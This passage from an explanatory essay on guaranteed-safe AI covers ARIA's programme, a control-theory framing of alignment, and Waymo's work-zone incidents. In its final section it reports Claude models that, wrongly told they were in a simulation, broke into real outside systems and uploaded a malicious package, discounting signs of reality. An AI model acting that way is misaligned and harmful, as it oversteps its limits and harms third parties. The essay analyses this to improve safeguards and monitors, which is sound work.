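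The first criterion requires something close to a complete, measurable state, and the second requires errors that stay bounded over the horizon. Dalrymple also asks for an existing controller or predictor to compare with, which provides the baseline necessary for a performance claim. The candidates include electricity grids, supply chains, telecommunications networks and weather prediction, although weather prediction fits the second criterion only over short horizons.

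These criteria show that the people most committed to the method chose to start with systems that resemble the tank. The criteria apply to early demonstrations, so they don't prove that the method must fail elsewhere.

The programme has since changed direction for two reasons, according to Ammann's revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026). AI had advanced faster than expected, so ARIA moved £18 million from training AI models to tools for mathematical modelling and proof. Timely international agreement on gatekeepers had also become less likely, so the programme now aims to make society more resilient. Neither reason is that the proofs were found not to work.

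The new programme starts with cybersecurity. Software suits the method because its designers define its states and so can list them all. Ammann cites an American defence programme in which formally verified components, including a small operating-system kernel called seL4, withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real machines, among them a crewed helicopter. Verifying large systems this way used to take enormous effort, which researchers in the new programme expect AI to reduce.

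Even formally verified software, however, is exposed to hazards outside its model. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into such systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware, because the proofs covered only the program's logical state. They respond by extending verification to sensors, chips and tamper detection, which adds to the list of modelled hazards but doesn't make it complete.

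For physical systems such as energy and transport networks, Ammann keeps the design of a main controller, a run-time monitor and a backup. Scientists don't know the full causal structure of the climate, ecosystems or whole economies, so the programme may have to verify that models of them are consistent instead of correct. A consistent model can still omit something important, such as the chemical in the water.

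### Is the world too complex to model?

The simplest objection to guaranteed-safe AI is that no model of the real world will ever be accurate enough. Dalrymple and colleagues give three replies.

They first say that a model can include its own uncertainty, so a less reliable model produces a weaker guarantee. This works when a designer can express the uncertainty, for example as a range for the farmers' releases. It doesn't work for the hydrants, because a designer can't put a range on something that isn't in the model.

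The second reply is that the most worrying AI systems would be able to carry out complicated plans reliably, and a world predictable enough for that should be predictable enough for a safety model. But a defender needs to know more than an attacker, just as a homeowner has to know about every unlocked window and a burglar only about one. An AI system may predict the results of its chosen plan very well even if no one can model every plan it might have chosen. Its knowledge may also be in a form that people can't audit.

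The third reply is the strongest. Every approach to safety depends on beliefs about the world, and a formal model at least makes them explicit, so that regulators and outside experts can challenge them. An engineer who tests the tank for a month and finds no problem also assumes that next month will be similar, usually without writing it down. This is a good argument for writing models, but it supports the word "guaranteed" only for readers who keep the assumptions in mind.

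Most people agree that the models are hard to build. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) includes guaranteed safety by design among its research areas but says that sound abstractions of physical laws "remain challenging to construct". If AI makes the proofs easy to produce, as the programme's supporters hope, then, as Ammann acknowledges, trust will depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, which people still have to understand and check.

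### Perrier's case for control theory

*Out of Control* (Perrier, 2025) argues that formal control theory should be central to alignment research. In Perrier's view, too many results are observations about particular AI models, with no common mathematics for comparing or combining them. Perrier proposes an "Alignment Control Stack" of ten layers, from physical hardware through training and behaviour to social institutions, each with its own states, measurements and possible interventions.

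A toy example connects two layers. In the training layer, the model's weights follow

next weights = weights − update + noise

This has the same form as the tank's equation, with many variables instead of one. In the behaviour layer, a safety score, such as a measure of toxicity, is a fixed linear combination of the weights plus more noise. A Kalman filter estimates the weights from the score, and a linear-quadratic regulator chooses the updates. Perrier notes that the filter and regulator are jointly optimal.

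They are optimal for that model, but together they form an LQG controller, so Doyle's result applies and nothing guarantees stability if an update changes the weights more strongly than the equation predicts. The safety score of a large neural network is also far from a fixed weighted sum of its weights. The example shows how to write an alignment problem as a control problem, but provides little evidence that the solution would be robust.

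Perrier anticipates the objection that AI systems are too complex for such methods, and replies that stochastic and robust control were designed for uncertain systems and that MPC already manages with approximate solutions and short horizons. This is a fair reply about computation, but approximating a solution is different from approximating the problem. MPC's proofs hold up much better when the optimizer stops early than when the model omits a state variable.

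Perrier says that Goodhart's law threatens every method based on optimization, and that robust MPC, worst-case optimization and game theory can account for attempts to exploit a flawed specification. They can do so only if someone has described the possible flaws, just as tube MPC needs a description of the disturbance set W.

The layered structure is the more useful part of the proposal. Each layer would guarantee something limited, such as a bound on how strongly its outputs respond to its inputs, and the next layer would rely only on that guarantee. A claim about safe behaviour would then have to account separately for randomness in the outputs and for errors left over from training. When the combined system fails, engineers could look for the layer whose guarantee did not hold. Perrier's more modest conclusion, that control theory can guide practical methods and provide bounds on uncertainty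 even without a perfect model, is easier to accept than the claim that control theory should be central.

### Waymo's cars in closed lanes

Waymo runs driverless taxis in 15 metropolitan areas, and its overall safety record is strong. The company claims its taxis have 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. An independent study found 1.28 crashes per million miles over roughly 50 million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026).

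On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on a California freeway, according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic. The state barred the company's driverless cars from freeways, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety", according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. Waymo said that the closure incident caused no injuries or collisions, and it paused driverless freeway rides in all its markets.

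The two facts are compatible because a crash rate averages over every mile. Suppose the cars enter a closed lane once per million miles and crash on one entry in a hundred. This adds only 0.01 to a rate of 1.28 crashes per million miles, so nobody would notice the risk to road workers in that lane from the overall rate.

Transport Topics' *Waymo Recalls Robotaxis Over Driving Through Work Zones* describes 13 earlier incidents, which suggest two causes. In Phoenix, six cars failed to recognize signs for closed ramps and drove past them. In San Francisco, seven cars drove between the cones into lanes under construction. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), a filing with the US road safety regulator, Waymo says this happened because the cars failed to recognize the work zones, gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both.

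In the Phoenix cases, the car's model of its surroundings omitted the closure, so the assumption of a completely measured state failed. The San Francisco cases resemble the hydrants. A planner that gives heavy weight to avoiding one hazard may steer the car towards another that it weights too lightly, and more caution about the first would make this worse. The filing doesn't describe the planning software in enough detail to confirm that reading.

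Knowing about the hazard was also not enough to remove it. Waymo began updating its software on 16 June to detect and avoid construction zones, according to *Software may allow vehicle to enter and drive in freeway construction zones* (2026). The November closure came almost five months later, and the state concluded that earlier corrections had not solved the problem. Before the cars can return to freeways, Waymo must show that they reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. They still carry passengers on ordinary streets, so in effect the regulator acted as the monitor and the smaller operating area as the backup policy.

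### Claude models in a simulation that was real

In the second case, the description of the whole environment was false. Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, the AI company Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) explains that testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

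A margin on prediction error would have done little here. A real server and a good simulation respond to the same command in the same way, so the models' next-step predictions could have been accurate throughout. Their error was about who would be harmed. An attack in a simulation harms nobody, so a planner that accepts that it is in one has no reason to penalize the damage.

Anthropic found that the models discounted signs that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It judged this behaviour misaligned but found no attempt at concealment in these four cases. A run-time monitor could have helped if it had tested the right claim, for example by checking whether the supposedly closed network could reach an outside address.

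Under another remedy, based on Knightian uncertainty, a planner could treat both "simulated" and "real" as possible and take only actions that are acceptable in either case. This would have ruled out the malicious upload, but also most of the test, since the models' task was to attack the systems in front of them. For tests like these, a network with no physical route to the internet is a more practical safeguard because it works regardless of what the model believes about its surroundings.
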